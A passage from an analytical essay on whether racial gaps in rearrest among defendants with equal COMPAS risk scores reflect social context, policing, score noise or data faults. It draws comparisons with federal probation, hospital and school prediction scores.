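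The competing-risks figure has its own problem, because custody prevents arrests. Take two groups of 100 people. In each, 50 people with settled lives have a 10 percent chance of a new arrest and 50 people with unsettled lives have a 40 percent chance, so each group would have 25 arrests if everyone stayed free. In the first group, probation officers quickly send half of the unsettled people back to jail, so that group has only 15 arrests. A standard survival analysis would put its arrest rate at about 20 percent (15 of the 75 people still free), while a competing-risks analysis would put it at 15 percent. Both would put the second group's rate at 25 percent.

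The larger gap correctly describes what happened to the two groups, but it comes entirely from the probation officers' decisions. The check therefore shows that the COMPAS gap does not depend on assuming independent censoring, but it does not rule out that different rates of return to custody contribute to the gap. Those rates could explain the gap only if officials sent high-risk white defendants back to custody more readily than high-risk Black defendants. If officials do the opposite, the true difference in risk is larger than estimated.

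### Why nine months is not when the gap began

Han and colleagues detect no difference between the two groups at short horizons and a significant one from day 270. Even a gap that existed from the first day would take time to detect, because the test needs enough arrests. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the groups start out alike and that hardship gradually separates them.

When two groups are about the same size, as they are in the low category, the expected value of the statistic is roughly

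*z* ≈ ln(hazard ratio) × √(new arrests / 4)

The corrected threshold is about 2.8. The next table gives the expected *z* if the hazard ratio stays at 1.25 from the first day.

| New arrests so far in the low category | Expected *z* |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 310 | 2.0 |
| 640 | 2.8 |
| 901 (all of them) | 3.3 |

Under a constant ratio, the test would typically detect a difference only after about 640 of the 901 arrests, though chance could make this earlier or later. In somewhat fewer than three in ten studies of this size, the test would not detect the difference at all.

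The early results rule out only large differences. After 100 arrests, the hazard ratio would have to be about 1.75 for the expected *z* to reach the threshold. A steady ratio of 1.25 would therefore be expected to produce no significant difference in the first months.

The gap between the survival curves widens as arrests accumulate, even if the ratio of daily risks stays constant, so the widening is not evidence of growing hardship either. With a constant ratio of 1.25, the gap is about 1.2 percentage points when 5 percent of white defendants have had a new arrest and nearly 4 points when 17 percent have.

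Researchers could look for a real change by estimating the hazard ratio separately for earlier and later months. In the low category, this comparison would be rough. If half of its 901 arrests fell in each period, the later ratio would have to be about 1.3 times the earlier one for the change to be statistically significant. A rise from 1.15 to 1.35 would probably be too small to detect.

Han and colleagues argue that the onset explains why studies with different follow-up periods can reach conflicting conclusions. This is true of conclusions about statistical significance. A researcher who stopped at six months would find no significant gap, while one who continued for two years would find a significant gap, even if nothing about the defendants' lives had changed. Reporting the hazard ratio and its confidence interval for each follow-up period would much reduce the conflict, because the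 early interval would be wide enough to include the later estimate.

### The medium- and high-risk categories

The *p*-values of 0.41 and 0.66 do not rule out a gap at medium or high ratings, where there are fewer white defendants to compare. A rough calculation from the crude shares gives 95 percent ranges for the gap of 3 to 8 points in the low category, 0 to 8 in the medium and −3 to 8 in the high. The medium and high ranges both include the low category's gap of 5.3 points.

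The gap in the medium category is only 1.3 points smaller than the gap in the low category, and that difference is uncertain by nearly 5 points in either direction. The records are therefore consistent with a gap of the same size in every category, but also with a gap only among people with low ratings.

ProPublica's own survival model from 2016 allows a more direct comparison because it estimates how the racial difference varies across score categories. Its coefficient for Black defendants with low scores is 0.279, or a hazard ratio of 1.32. Adding the interaction terms gives ratios of about 1.11 for medium scores and 1.09 for high scores. The differences between these two ratios and the low-score ratio narrowly miss statistical significance (*p* = 0.058 and 0.057).

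There is weak evidence that the gap is proportionally larger at low scores. This also depends on the scale, because the same gap in percentage points is a larger proportional increase when fewer people have a new arrest, as at low scores. The crude gaps in percentage points are closer together than the hazard ratios.

### Older readings of the same data

As the figure of 1.32 shows, the ProPublica analysis already contained a sizeable racial difference among low-rated defendants nine years before the survival test. ProPublica noted that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every category, but emphasized the comparison between high-rated and low-rated defendants of the same race. High-rated white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-rated white defendants, while the figure for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded from this that the score performed differently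 for the two groups.

The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that a *p*-value just above 0.05 means nothing in a sample of more than 10,000 people, where even trivial differences can be significant. They accused ProPublica of "data torturing" and said that it should have reported the size of the difference. Their objection to relying on significance in a large sample also applies to the survival test, although a hazard ratio of 1.25 is not trivial.

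Their reanalysis covers 5,278 Black and white defendants over two years. Besides the six-point gap in the low category, they found that 53 percent of white defendants and 56 percent of Black defendants in the medium category had a new arrest. In the high category, 73 percent of white defendants and 75 percent of Black defendants did. They described the two groups' rates as somewhat similar in all three categories.

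They then estimated the odds ratio for race, which compares Black and white defendants' odds of a new arrest. With age and sex held equal, the ratio was 1.45. When they also held the decile score equal, it fell to 1.09 and was no longer significant. They found no sign that the racial difference varied with the score, and concluded that a given COMPAS score means roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups.

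The reanalysis bears on the survival test because it adjusts for age and sex, two of the characteristics that could produce a gap even if housing and policing had no effect. For defendants in the low category (scores from 1 to 4), the unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.33, while the adjusted model implies about 1.1. Age, sex and the exact decile may therefore explain much of the gap among these defendants.

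However, the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The model fit that Flores and colleagues report implies a 95 percent range for the odds ratio of roughly 0.96 to 1.24, so their data also allow a moderate racial difference. They averaged over all ten scores, used a single two-year cutoff and relied on ProPublica's faulty two-year file. Odds ratios and hazard ratios are also different measures.

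Chouldechova judged the same records by eye, using a plot of the rate of new arrests for each race at each decile, with 95 percent confidence intervals. She observed that COMPAS "appears to adhere well" to equal rates. A gap of a few points is easy to miss in such a plot because each decile contains only a fraction of the sample. A test that combines the deciles can detect a small difference that has the same direction in most of them.

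### How the study changed

The April 2025 version made stronger claims, although its test was less strict. Han and colleagues ran an ordinary log-rank test at each horizon, looked for *p*-values below 0.05 without correcting for repeated testing, and placed the divergence at about seven months. The revised date is later because the corrected threshold is higher. With a constant hazard ratio of 1.25, the expected *z* reaches the uncorrected cutoff of 1.96 after about 310 arrests and the corrected cutoff of 2.8 after 640.

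The April and revised versions also interpret the dates differently. The April version attributes the later breakdown of parity to "cumulative and compounding societal inequalities". In an abstract presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Han and colleagues likewise report that disparities "emerge" with longer follow-up and suggest that outside factors may accumulate. The revised version mostly says that the disparity becomes *detectable* after nine months, which is all the test can establish.

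The description of the score also changed. The April version described the risk category as a "fully informative" proxy for decisions in the criminal justice system, and said the lack of a significant gap at medium and high ratings suggested that scores there "effectively capture recidivism patterns across racial groups". The revised version still treats the category as a proxy for decisions but no longer calls it fully informative. It is also more careful about non-significant results, reporting only that the test detected no disparity.

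The April version grouped people by their general COMPAS score and, separately, by their score for violent reoffending, and found a gap only among low-rated people in both cases. In ProPublica's 2016 model for the violence score, the racial difference did not vary significantly between categories, which gives that pattern little support. Violent arrests are much rarer, so any such variation is hard to detect.

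### What the rejection establishes

Han and colleagues conclude from the revised results that the risk assessment alone does not account for racial disparities in the time to rearrest. They name unequal access to housing, employment and social support as one possible explanation. They recommend policies that improve access to all three, especially for low-risk defendants, and cite research by Jacobs and Skeem on neighbourhoods and a field experiment on reentry support.

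They also acknowledge that they "cannot directly verify" whether socioeconomic conditions cause the disparity, because the data do not include those conditions. The records come from one county, and policing practices may affect who is rearrested.

There is solid statistical evidence that Black defendants in the low category as a whole had new arrests at a higher rate, for reasons the score category does not capture. The test does not establish that housing and employment are those reasons, because it rejects several assumptions jointly without identifying which one is false. Different policing after release could produce the same survival curves. So could differences in age or criminal record within the category, a serious possibility given that the odds ratio fell to 1.09 in the reanalysis by Flores and colleagues.

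The score may also fit these defendants poorly. According to Flores and colleagues, Northpointe developed the COMPAS recidivism scales for people under supervision after conviction, such as probationers, while Broward County uses them for people awaiting trial. A formula that weights age or past arrests correctly for probationers may weight them incorrectly for pretrial defendants. If so, a vendor could shrink the gap by refitting the formula.

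The rejection is therefore weak support for shifting the focus from improving algorithms to social policy. The case for housing or job programmes depends on evidence that they lower rearrest, which a comparison of survival curves by race cannot provide.

Han and colleagues propose linking the court records to data on housing, employment and support services. Researchers could then check whether the racial gap shrinks among people with the same score and similar circumstances. They would need to record those circumstances at release, before any new arrest could change them. They could already rerun the survival test within deciles and age groups, since the file includes ages.

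## Errors in recorded outcomes and in scores

Even if data on housing and employment were added to the COMPAS records, measurement errors could still create or hide a gap between groups with equal scores. The recorded outcome is a new arrest, which depends on what police do as well as what the defendant does. The score measures risk imperfectly, and ProPublica's files also contain mistakes.

### Arrest as a measure of offending

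Suppose Black and white defendants with the same rating commit offences equally often, but an offence leads to arrest 25 percent of the time for Black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants. The daily risk of a new arrest is roughly the offending rate times the chance of arrest per offence, so the hazard ratio is 25/20 = 1.25, the same ratio Han and colleagues estimate for low-rated defendants. This ratio would stay constant throughout follow-up, so researchers could not tell from the timing of arrests that policing was the cause.

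Arrest records can also understate a disparity in offending. If an offence were a fifth less likely to lead to arrest when the offender was Black, a hazard ratio of 1.25 for arrests would correspond to a ratio of about 1.56 for offending.

Evidence on the direction of error in arrest records differs by offence. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Butcher and colleagues estimated arrest rates for drug offences and driving under the influence from a national survey in which people report their own conduct. Black men who reported these offences were more likely to have been arrested than white men who did. Police find many such offences through patrols and stops, so the chance of arrest depends heavily on where they look.

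Some researchers therefore count only violent arrests, because they think police have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this practice with incident reports that police agencies in 16 US states sent to the FBI from 2007 to 2016. They kept about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The reports include offenders whom police never arrested.

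| Share of reported incidents that led to an arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes occurred. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Arrest rates for the two races were similar within each area, but Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders. Across the 16 states, the average gap within a state was 6 points, less than half the overall gap for simple assault.

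Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The reports cannot show which is right. After adjusting for the circumstances of each incident, they found small remaining racial differences for assault and larger ones for robbery. But the size and even the sign of the estimates depended on the sample of crimes, so they decline to interpret them as an effect of race.

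The figures also cover only crimes known to police, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent victimizations. Reporting rates are generally higher when the victim is Black, which may partly offset the lower arrest rate per reported crime.

A new arrest in the COMPAS records can be for a drug offence or an assault, so the net direction of the error is unknown. Using a single county removes contrasts like the one between Memphis and Nashville, but not differences between neighbourhoods. A 25 percent difference in the chance of arrest would not be unusual, since several differences in the table are larger.

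### When unequal policing leaves no gap

Heavier policing can also go undetected because it affects both the score and the outcome. Suppose two people are each arrested once a year, but police make an arrest for one offence in four where the first lives and one in two where the second lives. The first then commits about four offences a year and the second about two. If nothing changes, each can expect one arrest next year. A score that counts past arrests rates them equally and predicts their arrests equally well, although the first offends twice as often.

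Zilka and colleagues estimated how much this matters for four scores with public formulas: two from the Public Safety Assessment, one from a Virginia pretrial tool and one from a British reconviction scale. For people in Harris County, Texas, they estimated the total number of offences by dividing the number of arrests for each offence and demographic group by an estimated arrest rate. They then assigned the undetected offences at random within each group, with a higher chance of assignment for people who had more arrests for the same offence.

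Among people of the same age range and sex with similar arrest records, Black people's scores were higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range. Among people with similar partly simulated *crime* records, the difference was 4.5% to 11%. This difference persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, including how strongly past arrests predict undetected offences, which they had no data to measure. The estimates are still rough because they apply national arrest rates to one county. COMPAS is not among the four tools because its formula is secret.

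These results concern scores among people with similar conduct, not outcomes among people with similar scores.

### Policing as context or as error

Whether unequal policing is a direct effect of context or a measurement error depends on the outcome of interest. In the diagram below, *Y*\* is reoffending, *Y* is a recorded arrest and *P* is policing after release.

```
M   ------>  Y*
U   ------>  Y*
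Y*  ------>  Y
P   ------>  Y
```

The arrow from *P* to *Y* represents a direct effect of context if the outcome is arrest, and Han and colleagues count it as one. If the outcome is reoffending, that arrow represents an error in the record, and only the arrow from *U* to *Y*\* represents a direct effect of context.

People can lose their job over an arrest whatever they did, so a county that wants fewer people in jail has reason to study arrests. But a judge deciding whether to detain someone needs to know about future conduct. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that preventing flight and preventing violent crime are among the few purposes US courts accept as justifying pretrial detention. For a judge, an extra arrest that results from heavier patrols is therefore an error in the measure of conduct.

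The right remedy can depend on what caused the gap. Low-rated Black defendants have more new arrests than low-rated white defendants, so a vendor could close the gap by raising Black defendants' scores, which would make the score a better predictor of arrest. But if heavier policing produced the gap, judges would then detain more people because police watch them more closely. It would be better to change the patrols or have the score predict something other than arrest. Housing assistance might reduce offending in that case, but it would not remove the gap. If poor housing instead produced the gap by increasing offending, housing assistance could narrow it, and changing the patrols would not address the cause.

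A common objection to outcome gaps between groups with equal scores, as Elzayn and Goldin explain it, is that people with the same predicted risk then face different true risks, so decisions based on the score are less justified for one group. By the same reasoning as above, this objection holds only if the recorded outcome measures the risk that should guide the decision. The same problem arises when a hospital score predicts spending instead of illness.

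Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by asking people about their own offending, as researchers do in some other fields. They can also calculate how unequal arrest rates would have to be to explain a gap, as in the 25 and 20 percent example. Bao and colleagues warn that such corrections are hard to calibrate because nobody has a complete record of crime. They cite research showing that forcing a model to meet a fairness standard on wrongly recorded outcomes can make it less accurate and less fair on the true ones.

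### How noise in a score creates a gap

A score can also leave a gap because it measures risk with random error. Write *S* for the score, *T* for a person's true risk and ε for the error, so that *S* = *T* + ε. The **reliability** λ is the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects true risk:

λ = Var(*T*) / [Var(*T*) + Var(ε)]

Assume that true risk and error are both normally distributed, that their variances are the same in both groups, and that the error averages zero and is unrelated to true risk. For a person in group *g*, where the average risk is μ_*g*, the expected true risk given a score *s* is then

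E(*T* | *S* = *s*, *g*) = λ*s* + (1 − λ)μ_*g*

The estimate lies between the person's score and their group's average because an unusually high or low score is partly luck. For two people with the same score, the first term is equal and only the averages differ. The gap at equal scores is therefore

(1 − λ)(μ_A − μ_B)

Suppose average risk is 50 in group A and 40 in group B, and λ is 0.7. People with a score of 40 have an expected risk of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43 in group A and 40 in group B. At a score of 60, expected risk is 57 in group A and 54 in group B. The gap is 3 points at every score, although the software treats both groups identically and the gap has no other cause.

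Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a more general formula that allows for a biased evaluator. If prejudice adds *c* points to every score in group A, the gap becomes (1 − λ)(μ_A − μ_B) − λ*c*. In the example, a prejudice of about 4.3 points would reduce the gap to zero. The prejudiced score would then pass a test of equal outcomes, and removing the prejudice would make it fail.

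Noise of a plausible size could produce the gap in new arrests between Black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated low-risk. In ProPublica's two-year data, after a correction described below, 43 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. If those figures are the groups' average risks, a reliability of 0.6 implies a gap of (1 − 0.6) × 13 = 5.2 points, close to the 5.3 points observed among low-rated defendants. This estimate is rough because the formula applies to people with exactly the same score, while COMPAS categories are broad. Nobody has measured reliability in this sense, because true risk can't be observed.

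The score-perturbation check by Han and colleagues does not rule out this explanation either. They moved a random tenth of low-rated Black defendants up to the medium category and a random tenth of medium-rated white defendants down to the low category. The first change does not alter the average arrest rate of the remaining low-rated Black defendants. The second raises the rate for low-rated white defendants only from 17.3 to about 17.8 percent. The check covers some random misclassification but does not remove the noise already in the scores.

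However, noise and context can both contribute to the explanation, because the formula does not explain why average risk differs between the groups. If group A is younger, the gap at equal scores reflects age. If group A has worse housing and housing affects arrests, the gap is the part of that effect that the score does not capture.

#### Unequal reliability

The gap is constant only if reliability is the same in both groups, which is doubtful for scores that rely on arrest records. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalls that three past arrests suggested serious trouble if the man was white, but little except that he had lived in the city if he was Black. COMPAS also includes a question about whether there is much crime in a person's neighbourhood, which people may interpret differently.

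Suppose reliability is 0.6 in group A and 0.8 in group B, with the same averages as before.

| Score | Expected risk, group A | Expected risk, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| 60 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 80 | 68 | 72 | −4 |

The gap is largest at low scores, disappears at a score of 60 and reverses above it. A racial gap that appears only among defendants with low scores could therefore come from noisier scores for Black defendants.

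#### Scores that already allow for noise

A vendor could remove the gap by replacing each score with the expected true risk, λ*s* + (1 − λ)μ_*g*, which shrinks every score toward its group's average. Education researchers use a similar method, regression calibration, to replace a pupil's observed test score with its expected true value, given that score and other characteristics (*Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment*, 2025). They can estimate the noise in the scores from the margins of error that state education agencies publish.

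With a score of this kind, people with equal scores have equal expected risk, whatever their group. But two defendants with identical answers and records would receive different scores because of their race. In the first example, an original score of 40 would become 43 in group A and stay at 40 in group B. Shrinking all scores toward the overall average avoids this, but it leaves the 3-point gap in expected risk because people who had equal scores still do.

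Real risk scores often lie between these two cases. A model fitted to past outcomes makes less extreme predictions when its inputs are noisy, and inputs associated with race can move predictions part of the way toward each group's average.

### Faults in the ProPublica files

The best-known fault is that the two-year files include too many people with new arrests. Matias Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 extra people in the main file. Removing them lowers the overall two-year rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It doesn't change the false positive rates, because those depend only on people without a new arrest.

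Among people with medium or high scores, the correction lowers the rates from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants, so the gap grows from about 4 to about 6 points. In the low category, the corrected rates are 27 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, a gap of about 5 points. COMPAS is therefore further from predictive parity, the standard Northpointe prefers, than the original figures suggested.

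The survival analysis avoids this fault, though other faults could still matter. Barenstein estimates that 34 percent of people in the full data had a new arrest within two years, compared with 46 percent in the faulty file.

| Fault | Extent | Possible effect on a survival analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people with new arrests in the two-year file | 998 of 7,214 people | None |
| Criminal records attached to the wrong person | 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases | Usually blurs a gap; could create one if more common in one group |
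| No reliable record of deaths or moves out of Florida | Unknown | Makes the group with more of them look safer |
| Several COMPAS screening dates for one person | 688 of 11,757 people | May put someone in the wrong category or start follow-up on the wrong day |
| Negative periods of freedom | 63 of 11,757 people | Probably negligible |
| Age calculated for 2016 instead of the screening date | Everyone | Affects only analyses that adjust for age |

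Missing arrests could explain the whole gap in the low category only if their share differed greatly between the groups. If the true rate were 22.6 percent in both, the records would have to omit nearly a quarter of white defendants' new arrests and none of Black defendants'. The known matching errors are much too rare to produce that difference, though nobody knows how many people died or moved away.

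Race can also be recorded wrongly. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers' racial labels were inconsistent for everyone except people they labelled Black. Random mislabelling would normally make two groups look more alike, so it is more likely to hide a gap than to create one. *It's COMPASlicated* also notes that random noise in an outcome such as time to rearrest generally causes less trouble than noise in the variables used to compare people. Errors that differ by race are more serious, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) makes the same point about data on complex human behaviour in general.

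A final problem is which arrests should count. Bao and colleagues argue that a pretrial score should predict arrests only until the defendant's case closes, because a later arrest calls for a new assessment. Northpointe's guide sets a fixed period of two years. Han and colleagues follow some people for as long as 39 months, so their records include arrests that neither definition covers. Ending follow-up at two years would be a simple check, and ending it when each case closed would show whether the gap exists during the period when a pretrial score is supposed to guide decisions.

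## Studies that compare outcomes at equal scores or measure context

The racial gap among low-rated defendants in Broward County could be specific to COMPAS or to one county's arrest records. Researchers have made similar comparisons with other scores in federal probation, a hospital and a state school system. All of these comparisons share a weakness with the COMPAS survival test, because context is only one possible explanation for differences in outcomes that the score doesn't account for. A few studies also measure people's surroundings and test whether these predict outcomes among people with similar scores.

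### Rearrest at equal federal risk scores

Federal probation officers fill in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) when someone begins supervision. Its 15 items cover criminal history, work and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes, and they add up to a score from 0 to 18. Officers use the score to decide who needs the closest supervision and the most services.

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, matched 16,537 Black people under federal supervision with the same number of white people, pairing them by age, sex and type of offence. They followed everyone for at least a year, and for nearly three years on average. Overall, 31 percent of the Black group and 24 percent of the white group were arrested again. Lowenkamp worked for the office of the federal courts that developed the PCRA.

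| PCRA category | Any new arrest, Black | Any new arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that a given score corresponds to essentially the same probability of rearrest for both groups. At equal scores, the odds of any new arrest were 1.09 times as high for Black people, and the odds of a violent arrest were 1.20 times as high. Because trivial differences can be statistically significant in a sample this large, they required a *p*-value below 0.001. The difference for any arrest is small, but its *p*-value of about 0.003 would be significant at the threshold most studies use.

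In the full, unmatched sample of 48,475 people, the Black group was younger and more often male, and the odds ratios at equal scores were 1.23 for any arrest and 1.35 for violent arrest. On a logarithmic scale, matching removed more than half of the gap for any arrest and more than a third of the gap for violent arrest. The main COMPAS survival test resembles the unmatched comparison because it does not hold age or sex equal, so the federal results are a reason to suspect that age and sex explain part of the Broward County gap.

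When the outcome is any new arrest, the gap also changes direction along the scale. Black people were more likely than white people to have a new arrest in every category except the highest, where they were less likely to. A score that is less reliable for one group produces this pattern, as in the earlier example. The PCRA ranks Black people slightly less accurately. If we pick two people at random from the same group, one with a new arrest and one without, the person with the new arrest has the higher score 71 percent of the time among Black people and 74 percent among white people.

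Skeem and Lowenkamp also repeated the comparison using each part of the PCRA instead of the total score. The results show how much the gap depends on which score researchers use.

| Held equal, in the matched sample | Odds of any new arrest, Black relative to white |
|---|---|
| No score | 1.39 |
| Substance abuse | 1.45 |
| Social networks | 1.35 |
| Attitudes | 1.35 |
| Employment and education | 1.20 |
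| Criminal history | 1.10 |
| Total PCRA score | 1.09 |

Every row describes the same people, with the same homes, jobs and police. If researchers treated the gap at equal scores as the effect of context, they would find a large effect with one score and almost none with another.

Adjusting for criminal history alone leaves nearly as small a racial gap as adjusting for the whole PCRA. Skeem and Lowenkamp estimate that criminal history statistically mediates 76 percent of the relation between race and violent arrest. A long record may reflect past conduct or past policing, or it may lead officials to treat someone differently, and the estimate cannot separate these possibilities.

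They reject the objection that biased records merely predict biased arrests. The PCRA's other items improve the prediction of violent arrest beyond criminal history, and similar instruments predict offences that people report themselves. This is good evidence that the score reflects real differences in conduct. But unequal policing could affect both the records and the later arrests, which would keep the gap at equal scores small.

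### A hospital score that predicts spending

The largest gap in this group of studies comes from a score that predicted its target well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

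At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

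The software used a year of insurance claims to predict the next year's medical spending, not illness, and its spending predictions were nearly accurate for both groups. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same predicted spending.

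This gap is not evidence that context directly affects health. Suppose a hospital spends $1,600 a year on each chronic condition in group A and $2,000 in group B, and nobody's surroundings affect their health after scoring. An accurate score would then predict $8,000 for both a person with five conditions in group A and a person with four in group B. The groups differ in illness at equal scores only because the score predicts spending instead of illness.

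Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients to test how the choice of prediction target affects who gets high scores. Among patients in the top 3 percent of scores, 14.1 percent were Black when the model predicted total spending, and 26.7 percent were Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Each patient's housing, income and access to doctors were the same for both models.

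Context probably affects spending. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients can have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. The relationship with the doctor may matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those assigned to Black doctors were more likely to accept recommended preventive care.

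A researcher could therefore misread the hospital data in two ways. They could take the gap in illness at equal scores as evidence that context directly affects illness, although the gap could exist without any direct effect. They could also conclude from the near absence of a gap in spending that context has no effect on spending, when the score already reflected the lower spending on Black patients in the claims used to train it.

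### The direction of the gaps

A third comparison comes from schools. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these estimates with the outcomes of about 215,000 eighth-graders.

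The scores underestimated every group's chance of graduating, and more so for white students. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated 80 percent of the time, but students of other races reached that rate only at a score of nearly 0.6. White students were therefore more likely to graduate than students of other races with the same score. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have helped white students before equally at-risk students of other races.

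DEWS used race as an input, along with more than 40 other features. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that a score equal to the true probability given race and those features would leave no racial gap in outcomes at equal scores, so the gap here shows that the model fitted the students poorly. Wisconsin could have reduced the gap by recalibrating the scores, without changing its schools.

Standard measures of calibration error depend on sample size, so they can exaggerate differences in calibration when one group is much smaller (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*). If a score of 30 percent is exactly right for two groups, the observed rate will still typically differ from 30 percent by chance, by about 4 points with 100 people at that score and about 0.4 points with 10,000. A measure that averages these differences makes the scores look less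 accurate for the smaller group. In Wisconsin, the scores were closer to the truth for the smaller, non-white group, which is the opposite of what this bias would produce.

In all these fields, the group with worse outcomes overall also tends to have worse outcomes at equal scores.

| Score | Difference at equal or similar scores | Likely result if officials rely on the score |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, low category | Black defendants' rate of new arrest is 1.25 times as high | More lenient treatment than their arrest rate implies |
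| PCRA | Black people's odds of a violent arrest are 1.20 times as high | Less supervision and fewer services |
| Hospital score, 97th percentile | Black patients have 4.8 chronic conditions, white patients 3.8 | Less extra care than their illness warrants |
| DEWS | Non-white students graduate less often | Less help than their dropout risk warrants |

Four gaps in the same direction add little to the case for a direct effect of context after scoring. The groups in the table have more arrests, illness or dropout overall, so noise in the scores would produce gaps in that direction by itself. A gap in the opposite direction, like the one for any arrest in the highest PCRA category, is harder to explain by equal noise in both groups.

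The same statistical error has different consequences depending on what officials do with the score. Underestimating risk keeps a defendant out of detention but deprives a patient of a nurse's help. Elzayn and Goldin also point out that officials who know that outcomes differ between groups at equal scores, and can see a person's group, have an incentive to treat the groups differently. A judge who followed that incentive would be harsher to low-rated Black defendants, while a doctor would offer more help to Black patients.

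The hospital's doctors raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly, to 19.2 percent from the 18.3 percent expected if enrolment had depended only on the score and chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

Repayment is harder to compare because lenders observe it only for people who receive loans. Like judges deciding whom to release, lenders may hold Black applicants to a stricter standard than others with the same credit score. This stricter selection could offset worse circumstances after borrowing and leave repayment rates equal across groups.

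### Neighbourhoods measured in San Francisco

In *Neighborhood Risk Factors for Recidivism*, Jacobs and Skeem (2021) measured people's surroundings, which could only be inferred in the COMPAS survival test. They followed 2,218 people on probation in San Francisco for up to 1,000 days and divided their COMPAS scores, assigned by probation officers, into low, moderate and high thirds. The outcome was a new arrest or a revocation of probation, and 48 percent of the sample had one or the other.

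They used two main measures of each person's neighbourhood. **Concentrated disadvantage** combined small-area census data on poverty, unemployment and household income. **Disorder** combined police records of drug crime with observations from Google Street View. Observers noted signs such as litter, graffiti and abandoned cars, and judged how dangerous the streets looked.

Across the whole sample, disadvantage did not predict recidivism after adjustment for COMPAS category, age, sex, race and other neighbourhood measures. The hazard ratio was 1.04 for each standard deviation of disadvantage, and 1.11 for disorder. The results changed when Jacobs and Skeem let the effect vary with the score.

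| Hazard ratio per standard deviation | Low third | Moderate third | High third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated disadvantage | 1.24 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Disorder | 1.35 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

In the low third, their model predicts that 13 percent of people in very advantaged neighbourhoods would reoffend or have their probation revoked within a year, compared with 28 percent in very disadvantaged ones. Few people live in either kind of neighbourhood, since they lie two standard deviations either side of the average. Jacobs and Skeem attribute the pattern to saturation, meaning that someone with a long record, an addiction and no job is already likely to return to custody, so a disadvantaged neighbourhood adds little to the risk.

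This is the best direct support for Han and colleagues' interpretation of their own result, which also concerns low-rated people. By a rough calculation, if each standard deviation of disadvantage multiplies the hazard by 1.24, explaining a racial hazard ratio of 1.25 would require low-rated Black defendants to live in neighbourhoods about one standard deviation more disadvantaged than those of low-rated white defendants. For disorder, the difference would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation. Differences of this size are possible in a segregated county, but nobody has measured them for the Broward County defendants.

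In the San Francisco study, the hazard for Black people was still 1.23 times as high as for everyone else after adjustment for COMPAS category, age, sex and five neighbourhood measures. This gap is about the size of the one found in Broward County. The figure comes from a model in which neighbourhood effects were the same at every score, so neighbourhoods may explain more of the gap among low-rated people than it suggests. Even so, adding census data to the COMPAS records might not eliminate the gap.

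#### Confounding and coarse categories

Measuring neighbourhoods can identify a possible cause, but it does not show that moving people elsewhere would change their outcomes. Suppose neighbourhoods have no effect and the score does not account for addiction, which raises the chance of rearrest from 10 to 30 percent. If 60 percent of people rated low-risk in poor areas have an addiction, compared with 40 percent elsewhere, the rearrest rates will be 22 and 18 percent. A study that measured neighbourhood but not addiction would report a neighbourhood effect of 4 percentage points.

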